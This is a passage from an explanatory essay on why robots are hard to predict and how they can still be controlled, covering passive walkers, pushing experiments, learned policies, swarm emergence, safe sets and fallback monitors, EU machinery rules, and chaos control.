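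She also could not tell from the program how many robots to use. *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports that a single robot of the type Maris and te Boekhorst used produced no clusters. In Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg's *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (1994), by contrast, groups of one to five robots gathered 81 objects into one pile, and groups of three were the fastest. These robots had grippers with a switch that responded when they pushed more than a certain number of objects.

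Gauci and colleagues simplified the robots further. Each robot has one sensor, which detects whether it is pointing at nothing, an object or another robot, but not how far away that is. The robot has no memory and does no arithmetic. Its whole program is a table of six numbers, the left and right wheel speeds for each of the three readings. An evolutionary algorithm chose the numbers by testing candidates in simulation. In ten trials with five real robots and 20 polystyrene cylinders, an average of 86.5 per cent of the cylinders were in one cluster after ten minutes.

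In simulation, the robots found their way to the outside of the group of objects, then circled it and nudged the objects inwards. The six wheel speeds are easy to memorise, but it is hard to see from them that the robots will form a ring, so Gauci and colleagues ran the simulation to find out. Predicting the ring takes some computation, because nobody seems to have a quicker method than simulation, but the amount is small.

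### Walkers that never repeat a step

A passive walker is a pair of mechanical legs with no motors, sensors or program. It walks down a gentle slope because gravity swings each leg forward like a pendulum. Pfeifer and Bongard note that it works only on slopes of certain angles and that a soft rug is enough to stop it.

Ambarish Goswami, Benoit Thuilot and Bernard Espiau studied a simple mathematical model of such a machine in *A Study of the Passive Gait of a Compass-Like Biped Robot* (1998). The model has two straight legs joined at the hip, like a pair of compasses. A transition function calculates the legs' angles and speeds just after each foot lands from their values just after the previous landing. On a shallow slope, the walker settles into identical steps. On a steeper slope it limps, alternating long and short steps, so the pattern repeats every two steps. As the slope increases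 further, the pattern repeats every four steps, then every eight. Eventually no two steps are the same, although the model can keep walking this way indefinitely. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022) describes the same sequence and adds that the walker finally falls.

The slopes at which the pattern doubles are themselves regular. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (Zhao and colleagues) reports that each gap between them is roughly 4.67 times smaller than the one before. This ratio, the Feigenbaum constant, also appears in many other systems whose cycles double. Suppose the pattern doubles at slopes of 4 degrees and 4.5 degrees. The next doubling should then come about 0.5/4.67, or 0.11, degrees later. That gap and all later ones add up to about 0.5/3.67, or 0.14, degrees, so the series ends at about 4.64 degrees. An engineer can therefore estimate where the irregular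 steps will begin, even though she can't predict the steps themselves very far ahead.

In this model, the only obstacle to prediction is sensitivity to small differences in the starting state. The transition function is known and easy to compute, and no part of the state is hidden. But when the gait is chaotic, forecasts are accurate only for a limited time, as with the doubling map. With a real walker on a real slope, builders also lack some information, such as where the small bumps in the surface are.

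### The same push with different results

Outcomes can vary even when a robot does something that seems easier to predict than walking, such as pushing a box across a table. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (2016), Kuan-Ting Yu, Maria Bauza and colleagues had an industrial robot push flat objects with a round rod while they recorded the positions of the rod and the object and the force between them. They varied the surface material, the object's shape, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push. The robot controlled each push precisely, yet when it repeated the same push, the object didn't always end up in the same place.

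The two pushes are the same only in their visible state. Friction varies from one spot on a surface to another, and it can change as repeated pushes wear the surface or move dust around. The object's underside touches the table at tiny high points that nobody has mapped. So the result is hard to predict mostly because information is missing, as it was for the observer who could see the lamp but not the counter behind it.

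Some pushes also magnify small differences. If the rod pushes a long box almost exactly in the middle, a slight difference in friction can determine whether the box turns left or right, and once it starts turning, further pushing turns it more. A push near one end nearly always turns it the same way.

In a follow-up paper, *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017), Bauza and Alberto Rodriguez used a stochastic rule instead of seeking an exact prediction. They trained a model to predict the most likely result of a push and how much the results would vary, with the amount of variation depending on the push. The model became more accurate than the standard physical formulas after fewer than 100 examples and stopped improving before 1,000.

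The remaining scatter may come from a variable that the measurements leave out, so it isn't necessarily genuine chance. Another thousand pushes wouldn't reduce it, because more examples of the same measurements can't reveal a missing variable. A detailed friction map of the table might improve the forecasts.

### Robots run by learned policies

Many newer robots are controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Nobody writes the rules it follows, because the network is trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. Engineers can read every number in the network, but the robot may still behave differently on two runs that look identical to them.

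One reason is that many of these policies choose actions at random. A network shown a cup may assign a probability of 0.6 to reaching from the left and 0.4 to reaching from the right, then draw one. Other policies start from a list of random numbers and gradually refine it into a movement. The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so when an engineer can't predict the draws, it is usually only because they don't know the seed.

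Turning off the random choices may not be enough to make a robot predictable, because computers round their results, and rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the processors that run neural networks divide long sums among many parallel units, so the order of additions can vary, and the total can vary with it.

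Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in a language model in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They entered the same request 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then began to diverge. The main cause was variation in the number of requests the server handled together, which changed how it divided up the sums. When they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on this number, all 1,000 answers were the same.

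The variation came from a hidden part of the full state, which included other people's requests. A robot that sends its camera images to a shared server could be affected in the same way. A robot that processes them on its own computer is less exposed to this problem, though other parallel calculations may still vary in order.

Timing matters more for robots than for chatbots, because a robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine, 2025) addresses this delay for policies that produce a short series of movements at a time. Its method computes the next series while the robot is still carrying out the current one. If a robot's hand moves at 50 centimetres a second, it travels 5 centimetres between the camera image and the network's response when that response takes 100 milliseconds,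 and 6 centimetres when the next one takes 120.

A small difference in rounding or timing usually has no visible effect. But when two movements have almost the same score, it can change which one the robot makes, and the next camera image will be different as a result. An engineer predicting the whole run would need the seed, the order of the calculations, the timing and an accurate model of the room. She would also have to run the network at every step, since nobody has a general shortcut for predicting its output. That computation is manageable if her computer is as fast as the robot's.

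### Six agents moving in a circle

The emergence test depends on how hard it is for an observer to connect a design with what it does. Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that the type of emergence also depends on what the observer knows. In their example, someone comes across six agents evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each moving at a speed of 1 and completing a lap in 2π (about 6.3) seconds.

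Vega and Nowzari call this behaviour milling. It requires the agents' average speed to be above zero and their "circliness" to be exactly zero. Circliness is the difference between the agents' largest and smallest distances from the centre, divided by the smallest. Anyone who records the six positions can check both conditions, but several mechanisms from different classes fit the same record.

| What the observer learns about the agents | Class |
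|---|---|
| They are parts of one rigid object, like ducks on a merry-go-round | No emergence |
| Outside forces carry them round, and they don't react to each other | Nominal |
| Each turns one way when it detects another agent ahead and the opposite way when it doesn't | Weak |
| Each follows a controller designed to circle a target and stay apart from its neighbours | Weak |

In nominal emergence, each agent's motion depends only on its own state and outside influences, while in weak emergence it also depends on the other agents. Vega and Nowzari add strong emergence for behaviour that can't be reduced to the parts, but none of the milling agents' behaviour is of this kind.

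These classes build on Fromm's earlier scheme in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, which also rates how predictable each class is. Fromm calls nominal emergence predictable, and weak emergence predictable in principle though not in every detail. The milling example shows that this rating can't be a general guide. As long as nothing disturbs the agents, an observer who knows their speed and current positions can predict all four versions equally well. The passive walker's steps can be chaotic even though it isn't a group of agents.

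The mechanism matters when something disturbs the circle. If someone holds one agent still, the merry-go-round stops. Agents carried round by outside forces will keep moving until they run into the stopped one, while agents that react to each other may rearrange themselves. An observer who has only watched the undisturbed circle can't tell which of these will happen.

Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is ultimately subjective, because two observers can watch the same system at the same moment and classify it differently. Some of the classification does depend on the observer's choices, such as how closely she looks and what she includes in the system. But Vega and Nowzari's definitions also rely on whether an agent reacts to its neighbours, which is a fact about the agent. Observers who disagree about this can hold one agent still and see what the others do.

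### When a goal is only apparent

The walker and the pushed box are hard to predict but have no goals, and the walker's steps would be no more purposeful if a Geiger counter supplied the small disturbances to its legs. This fits Dennett's objection. The learned policies fit it too, because a robot that reliably picks up the cup, from the left on one run and the right on the next, shows the same goal whether a random seed, a rounding error or radioactive decay determined the direction.

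The Didabots are harder for an observer to interpret because they produce a result that people want. Pfeifer reports that people asked what the robots are doing often answer "They are cleaning up" or "They are trying to get the cubes into clusters". He accepts the first answer as an observer's description of the behaviour. The second is a problem because it ascribes an intention, and the designers know they programmed the robots only to avoid obstacles.

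An observer could defend the second answer on Dennett's terms, because the rule about turning away from obstacles predicts the robots' behavior in more conditions than the assumption that they want clusters. Both correctly predict that clusters will form in the original arena, but the rule also predicts what happens when the conditions change. If the cubes are too wide to fit between the sensors, a robot that wanted clusters might try to push them another way, but a Didabot turns away. If someone removes the walls, the Didabots drive off and leave the cubes behind.

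The mechanical rule is also very short, so Orseau and colleagues' test for telling agents from devices would probably classify a Didabot as a device. An observer who saw only the finished clusters would be unlikely to reach that conclusion. Pfeifer and Bongard warn that people who look at only part of an agent often credit it with more brainpower than it has. Here, observers overlook the gap between the two sensors.

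The engineer in Ronald and Sipper's story evolved a robot by selecting programs for how well they collected rubbish, so there is reason to expect the robot to keep collecting rubbish when it lies in new places. But the selection covered only the conditions in which the robot evolved. If the robot had learned to approach anything pale on a dark carpet, for instance, an observer who assumed that it wanted rubbish would be wrong about what it would do with a white shoe.

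## How can a robot be controlled without predicting what it will do?

A builder who shuts a cleaning robot in the kitchen can be sure it will still be there in an hour, even if she has no idea where in the kitchen it will be. To control the robot, she has to be able to choose its state, or at least rule some states out, and she can often do that without predicting which state it will be in. She does need to know how the robot responds to her corrections, and how far anything else can push it between corrections.

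### Control and feedback

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, Dennett says that A controls B if A can "drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants" it to be in. A lacks control to the extent that it can't get B into a state that A wants and B could be in. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, quotes this definition and notes that the wants needn't be human ones. A camera's autofocus controls the lenses because it has the goal of a sharp image and moves them until it gets one. The photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on.

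The autofocus doesn't need to know how the runners in the picture will move. Such knowledge wouldn't be enough for control either. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second, but they can't postpone it. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) uses ballistic trajectories to show that causing something isn't the same as controlling it. A gunner causes a shell's flight and may know exactly where it will land, but she can't change its course after firing.

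Control also requires more than a single success. Gentry adopts the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's condition that a controller must come close to its goal across a well-chosen range of circumstances, and must do so by the process that normally produces its successes. A robot that reaches its charger because someone pushed it there doesn't meet this condition.

Most controllers deal with unpredictability through feedback. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control* describes a loop in which a controller observes a system, compares what it observes with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. Disturbances that the controller can't influence also affect the system, but the controller doesn't have to foresee them because it reacts to their effects.

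### A robot in a corridor

Suppose *x*(*t*) is how many centimetres a robot is from the middle of a corridor at step *t*, with positive numbers on the right and negative ones on the left. Its position changes by the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = 2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*),

where *u* is the steering correction and *w* is a disturbance, such as a bump in the floor, that is never larger than 1 in size. Without steering, every deviation doubles. If one bump moves the robot 1 centimetre off the middle line at step 1 and nothing else disturbs it, the rule puts it more than 5 kilometres away at step 20.

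Now let the controller measure *x* and choose *u* = −2*x*. The two terms in *x* cancel, which leaves

*x*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*).

After the first correction, the robot therefore always stays within 1 centimetre of the middle. The disturbance *w* might come from a die whose faces stand for −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Throws of 6, 1, 4 and 3 would put the robot at 1, −1, 0.2 and −0.2. Its position is as hard to predict as the die, but it never leaves the strip. The limit would still be 1 centimetre if *w* came from a hidden program, or from an opponent who watches the robot and always pushes it in the worst direction.

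No controller that has to choose *u* before the disturbance arrives can guarantee that the robot ends up less than 1 centimetre from the middle. The disturbance can push the robot 1 centimetre to either side, and the two resulting positions are 2 centimetres apart, so at least one is 1 centimetre or more from the middle.

The controller can also keep the robot near any other position *r* by choosing *u* = *r* − 2*x*, which gives *x*(*t* + 1) = *r* + *w*(*t*). It can therefore drive the robot to within a centimetre of any chosen position, which meets Dennett's definition with the kind of tolerance that real controllers always need.

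If the controller's measurement of *x* can be wrong by up to *e*, the cancellation is no longer exact. The system doubles the error before the correction takes effect, so the limit becomes 1 + 2*e*. With an error of up to 0.1 centimetres, the robot stays within 1.2 centimetres of the middle.

The controller also relies on knowing that deviations double. If they really grow by a factor *a* while the controller still uses *u* = −2*x*, the result is

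*x*(*t* + 1) = (*a* − 2)*x*(*t*) + *w*(*t*).

With *a* = 2.5, half of each deviation remains after each step, and once the robot is within 2 centimetres it stays there. With *a* = 3, each deviation remains in full, and a run of pushes to the same side can carry the robot arbitrarily far. With *a* = 3.5, deviations grow by half at every step despite the steering. So the builder needs a fairly accurate model of how the robot responds, even though she doesn't need to forecast the bumps.

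### Why distant spacecraft have to control themselves

Old measurements cause more trouble than slightly wrong ones. Suppose each correction depends on a measurement of *x* from *d* steps earlier. The controller remembers its own corrections and can work out where the robot would be without disturbances, but it doesn't know about the last *d* bumps. The oldest of them has had the most time to double, so the estimate may be off by

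1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*d*−1) = 2^*d* − 1.

Substituting this for *e* in 1 + 2*e* gives a limit of 2^(*d*+1) − 1. One step of delay raises the limit from 1 to 3, and ten steps raise it to 2,047.

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett discussed spacecraft that are too far away for people on Earth to steer in time, so their designers have to build them to control themselves. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth. At 10 minutes each way, a command from Earth relies on measurements that are 20 minutes old when it arrives. If a craft's deviations doubled every minute, controllers on Earth could guarantee only that the deviation would stay within 2,097,151, while an on-board computer running the same simple rule without the delay could guarantee that it would stay within 1.

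Dennett thought that a much more powerful form of this self-control is what people should want from free will. In the 2019 lecture he held that it depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism. The corridor robot is far too simple to have free will, but it supports his claim, since its controller works equally well whether or not the bumps follow a rule. Dennett added that an agent needs some privacy for its thinking so that others can't turn it into a puppet, but it doesn't need to be absolutely unpredictable.

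### Sets the robot never leaves

Real motors have limits, so suppose the corridor robot can steer by at most 3 centimetres per step, which means *u* lies between −3 and 3. From *x* = 2, the strongest correction to the left gives 4 − 3 = 1, and the worst disturbance brings the robot back to 2. The controller can do at least as well from any position closer to the middle, so a robot that starts within 2 centimetres of the middle can stay within 2 centimetres of it for ever.

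From *x* = 2.5, the robot may go out of control. The strongest correction gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the worst disturbance then takes the robot to 3. If the worst disturbance keeps recurring, the robot goes on to 4, 6 and 10.

Control engineers call a set like the strip from −2 to 2 a robust controlled invariant set. Every state in the set must have at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance within the bound. If the builder can prove this for one step, it holds for every later step, because each step starts from a state in the set, so she doesn't need to predict where the robot will be after a thousand steps.

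The guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds its bound. Suppose a person bumps into the robot in the middle of the corridor and pushes it to *x* = 4. Even with full steering and no further disturbance, it moves to 5, then 7, then 11. The builder chose the bound of 1 based on what she knew about the floor, and she can't confirm it by calculating within the model.

Finding a safe set can also take too much computation. For the corridor robot it takes a few lines of algebra. But a robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 100^12, or 10^24, cells, which is too many to check. Engineers therefore look for sets with simple shapes that a formula can describe. These are usually smaller than the largest safe set, so the robot has to avoid some harmless states.

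### A simple controller that guards a complex one

A safe set lets a builder use a controller she doesn't understand. Suppose a trained neural network steers the corridor robot, again with *u* between −3 and 3. Before each correction takes effect, a short program checks whether 2*x* + *u* lies between −1 and 1. If it does, the next position will be within 2 centimetres of the middle whatever the floor's effect, so the program applies the correction. Otherwise, it uses *u* = −2*x*, or the nearest value the motor can produce.

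At *x* = 1.2, for example, the network might choose *u* = −1.8. Since 2.4 − 1.8 is 0.6, the program allows this. If the network chose *u* = 0.5, the sum would be 2.9 and the robot could end up at 3.9, so the program would steer by −2.4 instead. The builder has to verify only the check and the fallback, even if the network has millions of parameters or draws its choices from a Geiger tube.

Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has its own sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The short program has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a failure. If it waited until the corridor robot was at 2.5, the fallback would start too late.

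For a mobile robot, the fallback is often to brake. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It stops after 2.2 seconds, having travelled 2.4 metres. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 3.5 metres. Together they cover about 5.9 metres, so if the robot brakes whenever it detects somebody within 6 metres, it will stop before they meet, whatever task it was doing.

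Some robots can't stay safe simply by stopping. A drone can't stop its motors in mid-air, and a walking robot that freezes with one foot off the ground will probably fall over. The monitor may also share a fault with the controller. If both use the same broken camera, both will have the wrong position for the robot. And since the guarantee covers only the states to avoid, a robot whose monitor overrides its controller at every step may be safe but never finish a job.

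### When no method can find the answer

For some machines, nobody can be sure of finding out whether they will ever reach a bad state. A hybrid automaton is a model of a machine that switches between modes, each with its own rule for continuous change. A heating system, for example, has the modes "on" and "off", and the temperature rises in one and falls in the other. To verify that the system is safe, an engineer must show that no sequence of switches and temperatures leads to a bad state, such as an overheated boiler.

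In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya examined how complex these models can become before no algorithm can determine, for all of them, whether they reach the bad state. They proved that an algorithm exists for models in which every variable changes at a rate within set limits and is reset whenever those limits change. No such algorithm exists for a slightly wider class, even if the models have only several ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, which can pause and later resume from the same reading. The variables in these models can store the numbers a computer program works with, so determining whether the model reaches the bad state amounts to determining whether the program halts.

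As with the halting problem, engineers can still verify many individual machines. They usually compute a set that contains every state the machine can reach, and probably some that it can't. If the set contains no bad state, the machine is safe. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive, because the machine may be unable to reach the bad states in the set.

The corridor robot shows how an over-estimate can raise a false alarm. Suppose *x* is between −1 and 1, the controller uses *u* = −2*x*, and a program calculates the range of each term separately. It finds that 2*x* and −2*x* each lie between −2 and 2, and that *w* lies between −1 and 1. Adding these ranges puts the next position between −5 and 5, and repeating the calculation widens the range to between −21 and 21. The true range is always −1 to 1, because the terms in *x* cancel. Simplifying the formula first gives the right answer. Much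 of the work in verifying real robots is finding descriptions that keep such over-estimates small.

### Swarms

Groups of robots are harder to control, and some researchers have blamed this on their unpredictability. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, wrote that systems with emergent properties are unpredictable "and therefore hard to control". But unpredictable systems aren't always hard to control, since a single line of arithmetic controls the corridor robot even though nobody can predict its next position.

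Fromm's worry is better founded if it is about predicting how changes to the individual robots will affect the group. To control the group, a builder has to know which change to the robots will produce the result she wants. For example, someone who wanted the Didabots to make three clusters of cubes instead of two wouldn't know which line of their short program to change.

Fromm himself qualified the claim, arguing that engineers can control a system much better if they can roughly anticipate which kinds of event may occur than if they see no regularities at all. He proposed that the engineer start from the group behaviour she wants and narrow down the roles the individuals could play, then simulate the group to see what those roles produce, and repeat both steps until the results agree. Gauci and colleagues did something similar when they used simulated evolution to choose their robots'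 six wheel speeds.

In *Robot Swarms in an Uncertain World*, Bogatyreva and Shillerov rejected the belief that a group needs chaos to adapt. They wanted "self-organisation but under our control" for swarms that explore other planets, where signal delays rule out central control. Their model is based on about twenty years of observing ants in Kazakhstan and Western Siberia, including about 1,000 hours of records of what individually marked workers did.

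They describe the state of a group by how evenly its members contribute. If *q*ₖ is the share that robot *k* contributes and there are *n* robots, the index is

*h* = −(Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ) / log *n*.

If four robots each do a quarter of the work, *h* is 1. If one does 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, *h* is about 0.68. Dividing by log *n* makes groups of different sizes comparable, which is useful because robots break down or get lost. If one of four equally busy robots fails and the others share its work equally, *h* is still 1.

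Bogatyreva and Shillerov distinguish 27 possible group states and argue that a group adapts by moving between them along a limited number of paths, which designers could program. Designers would then need a short list of permitted changes instead of a forecast for every robot. But all of Bogatyreva and Shillerov's data come from ants, which may have rules for cooperating that robots lack. The index also leaves out a lot, including which task the group is doing, so four robots that share digging a hole equally have the same *h* as four that share filling it equally.

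### Treating messy motion as random

In *Low rattling* (2021), Pavel Chvykov, Jeremy England and colleagues tested a way to predict and steer a group of real robots. Each robot has a body and two arms that flap in a programmed pattern. A robot on its own hardly gets anywhere, but several inside a small ring push one another around. Where they go depends on details of friction and contact that nobody can measure well enough to follow.

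Chvykov and colleagues therefore treated the motion as random, although the arms followed a fixed programme. The model allows the random jolts to be stronger in some arrangements of the robots than in others. They called the strength of the jolts in an arrangement *q* its rattling, *R*(*q*), and predicted that the share of time the group spends there is proportional to

e^(−γ*R*(*q*)),

where γ is a constant of roughly 1. The group ends up mostly in arrangements with low rattling, because it seldom gets shaken out of them.

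A group with only two arrangements shows why. Suppose it leaves arrangement A with probability 0.1 at each step and arrangement B with probability 0.4. In the long run, it leaves A as often as it leaves B, so 0.1 times its share of time in A equals 0.4 times its share in B, and it spends 80 per cent of its time in A. When it leaves might depend on chance or on a speck of dust under one robot, but the 80 per cent follows from the two probabilities alone.

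In the experiments, the robots settled into orderly, repeating dances, and the model predicted which arrangements they favoured. The researchers could also choose between dances by changing the pattern in which the arms flapped, because the group settled into whichever arrangements had low rattling under the new pattern. When they made the arms move more randomly, the order faded. The robots could therefore organise themselves despite unpredictable collisions, but they needed a regular pattern in their own movements.

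These groups were small, and the method depends on motion irregular enough to look random. It also gives only the share of time a group spends in each arrangement, so a builder who knows that a group spends 99 per cent of its time in harmless arrangements still has to worry about the other 1 per cent.

The builder can guarantee that robots in a swarm won't collide by limiting how each one moves. Suppose no robot can move more than 5 centimetres in a step, and each stays where it is unless all the others are more than 10 centimetres away. Two robots heading straight for each other close the gap by at most 10 centimetres in a step, so they can't collide, whatever pattern the swarm forms. The builder can prove this for one pair, and the same proof applies to every pair in a swarm of a thousand. The drawback of such a cautious rule is that robots that come within 10 centimetres of each other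 will never move again.

### What safety rules ask builders to show

In the European Union, machines that learn will soon come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. According to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period.

The regulation's safety requirements, adopted in 2023, include special conditions for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", but they don't require manufacturers to predict every movement. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which is much like requiring it to stay in a safe set. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions,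 and the manufacturer must ensure that these data stay available for a year, solely so that national authorities can check that the machine complies.

Manufacturers must have an independent body assess six categories of product, rather than rely on their own assessment. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists among them vehicle lifts, some guards, and safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour.

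The regulation doesn't define that last phrase. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that it might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the far more common ones whose training ends beforehand. A network that has stopped learning may have a fixed transition function and still surprise the people working near it. Under the narrower reading, such a network could be exempt from the independent assessment even though its behaviour is no easier to check.

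Machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, but lawmakers removed it in 2026. Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise this decision on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to some of the AI Act's duties, such as those on data governance and quality management, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements for AI. In the meantime, manufacturers can use the technical standards written for the AI Act, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

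Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift truck whose AI system is supposed to detect people and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise him, and the driver has to brake to save him. An engineer can prove that the brakes will stop the truck within a certain distance, but that proof doesn't help if nothing triggers them. In the corridor example, the builder could put a limit *e* on the measurement error. Nobody can put a similar limit on a trained detector that may miss a person, so engineers have to estimate from tests how often it fails. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without a miss, in conditions like those in the warehouse where the truck will work.

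## When does the source of a robot's unpredictability change how it should be controlled?

A controller can often keep a robot in a safe set of states even if nobody knows whether its disturbances follow a rule or come from genuine chance. Knowing which may still give an engineer reason to change her methods. If they follow a rule, she might be able to steer the robot with very small corrections, detect a disturbance before it arrives, or reproduce a failure in the workshop. But a rule can also make a whole fleet fail at once, and an opponent might learn it.

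### Steering chaos with small nudges

The logistic map is a simple chaotic rule,

*x*′ = *rx*(1 − *x*),

where *r* is a setting that the engineer can adjust. At *r* = 3.9, *x* wanders irregularly between about 0.1 and 0.975. If *x* is exactly 2.9/3.9, or about 0.7436, the rule returns the same value and *x* stays there. But the balance is unstable. Each step multiplies a small deviation by about −1.9, which puts *x* on the other side of the balance point and nearly twice as far away.

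Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion by making small, well-timed changes to a setting such as *r*. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies their method to this map. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. She chooses an unstable regular motion, such as staying at 0.7436 or repeating a cycle of several values.
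2. She works out how deviations grow near it, and how much a change in *r* shifts the next value. At 0.7436, raising *r* by *m* adds about 0.19*m*.
3. She leaves *r* at 3.9 and waits until *x* happens to come close to 0.7436.
4. If *x* is then off by *d*, she chooses *m* so that −1.9*d* + 0.19*m* = 0, which gives *m* = 10*d*.
5. She measures *x* again and repeats the correction at every step.

Suppose she can't change *r* by more than 0.1, so she can act only when *x* is within 0.01 of its target. At *x* = 0.7486 the deviation is 0.005, and she raises *r* to 3.95. The next deviation is about 0.0002, whereas without the change it would have been almost 0.01. Her next correction is about 0.002, and later ones are smaller.

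The wait in step 3 can be long. If *x* visited all parts of its range equally often, it would come close enough about once every 44 steps. Halving the permitted change in *r* would double the wait.

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles and passes near them as it wanders, so an engineer can choose among many regular motions. In a system that has settled into a stable cycle, small changes to a setting alter that cycle only slightly. Experimenters have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a laser and a chemical reaction. They don't need the system's equations, because they can reconstruct its state from a series of past measurements.

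Sensitivity also lets an engineer steer towards a distant target, as Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) demonstrated. The doubling map takes 0.3 to 0.2 in ten steps. If she adds 1/2,048 to the starting value, ten doublings turn that into a shift of 0.5, and the map reaches 0.7. The lamp that lights whenever *x* is at least 1/2 will then be on at that step instead of off.

Nobody can steer a series of independent coin tosses in the same way, because nudging the coin now has no effect on the tenth toss from now. So although the lamp's flashes can have the same statistics as coin tosses, the source matters to an engineer who can intervene. She also has to measure *x* precisely, because she can't work out which nudge to give from the flashes alone.

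Noise limits what small nudges can do. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes that the corrections shrink to nothing without noise, but that noise can cause occasional bursts in which the system wanders far from the chosen cycle. Suppose a random jolt changes *x* after each correction to the logistic map. If the jolts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a third of 0.01, about one in 370 pushes *x* out of reach, and the engineer has to wait for it to return. Whether the jolts come from a Geiger tube or a pseudo-random program matters only if she can calculate the program's next output in time to cancel it.

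### A robot with a chaotic circuit

Steingrube, Timme and colleagues built a six-legged robot that gets all its gaits from one circuit of two artificial neurons (*Self-organized adaptation of a simple neural circuit enables complex robot behaviour*, 2011). At each step, a neuron's new output depends on a weighted sum of the old outputs, and without control the outputs vary chaotically.

The robot's sensors select a period *p*, and the controller compares each output with its value *p* steps earlier:

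Δ(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − *p*).

Every *p* + 1 steps, the method feeds a correction based on these differences back into the neurons. The strength of the correction adapts while the differences persist. Once the outputs repeat every *p* steps, the differences are zero and the correction disappears. Ott and colleagues' method requires knowing the target cycle in advance, but this one finds a cycle and stabilises it at the same time.

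| What the sensors detect | Period | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Level floor | 5 | Walks with a medium-fast gait |
| Upward slope or holes | 8 | Moves its legs in a wave |
| Downward slope | 6 | Mixes the two gaits |
| Light | 4 | Walks fast towards the light |
| Strong light | 1 | Rests |
| Loss of ground contact | None (chaos) | Moves its legs irregularly to find a foothold |

With 18 sensors and 18 motors, the robot could perform 11 basic behaviours. It could also learn which gait to use. On a steep slope, it tried one gait after another until its energy use fell to normal. The next time it reached the slope, it immediately chose the gait that had worked.

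When a front leg got stuck in a hole, the robot freed it by letting the circuit run chaotically. A regular gait failed because it never lifted the leg out. Steingrube and colleagues remark that other pattern generators, such as a random-number generator, couldn't combine their circuit's features so easily. This is plausible for the gaits, since independent random numbers contain no hidden cycles to stabilise. But they compared the chaotic leg movements only with a regular gait, so random movements might have freed the leg just as well.

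The circuit was also unusually easy to control. It ran as a program on a small computer, so the controller could read the circuit's state exactly, whereas nobody can measure the friction under the robot's six feet that precisely.

### Ignorance and chance in robot learning

Engineers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. In Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, uncertainty is epistemic if the person building a model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (or aleatoric) if she doesn't. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states a standard formula for separating the two in a robot's actions:

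total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages.

Suppose two trained models fit the robot's data equally well. One predicts that its hand will move 10 centimetres on average, the other predicts 16, and both give a variance of 4. Their combined prediction has a variance of 13, of which 4 is aleatoric and 9 is epistemic. More data might remove the epistemic part by showing which average is right, but it would leave the aleatoric part.

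The formula treats genuine chance and apparent chance the same way. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that a die roll counts as aleatoric only in a model that leaves out the details of the throw, while under standard quantum mechanics, radioactive decay is random by physical law.

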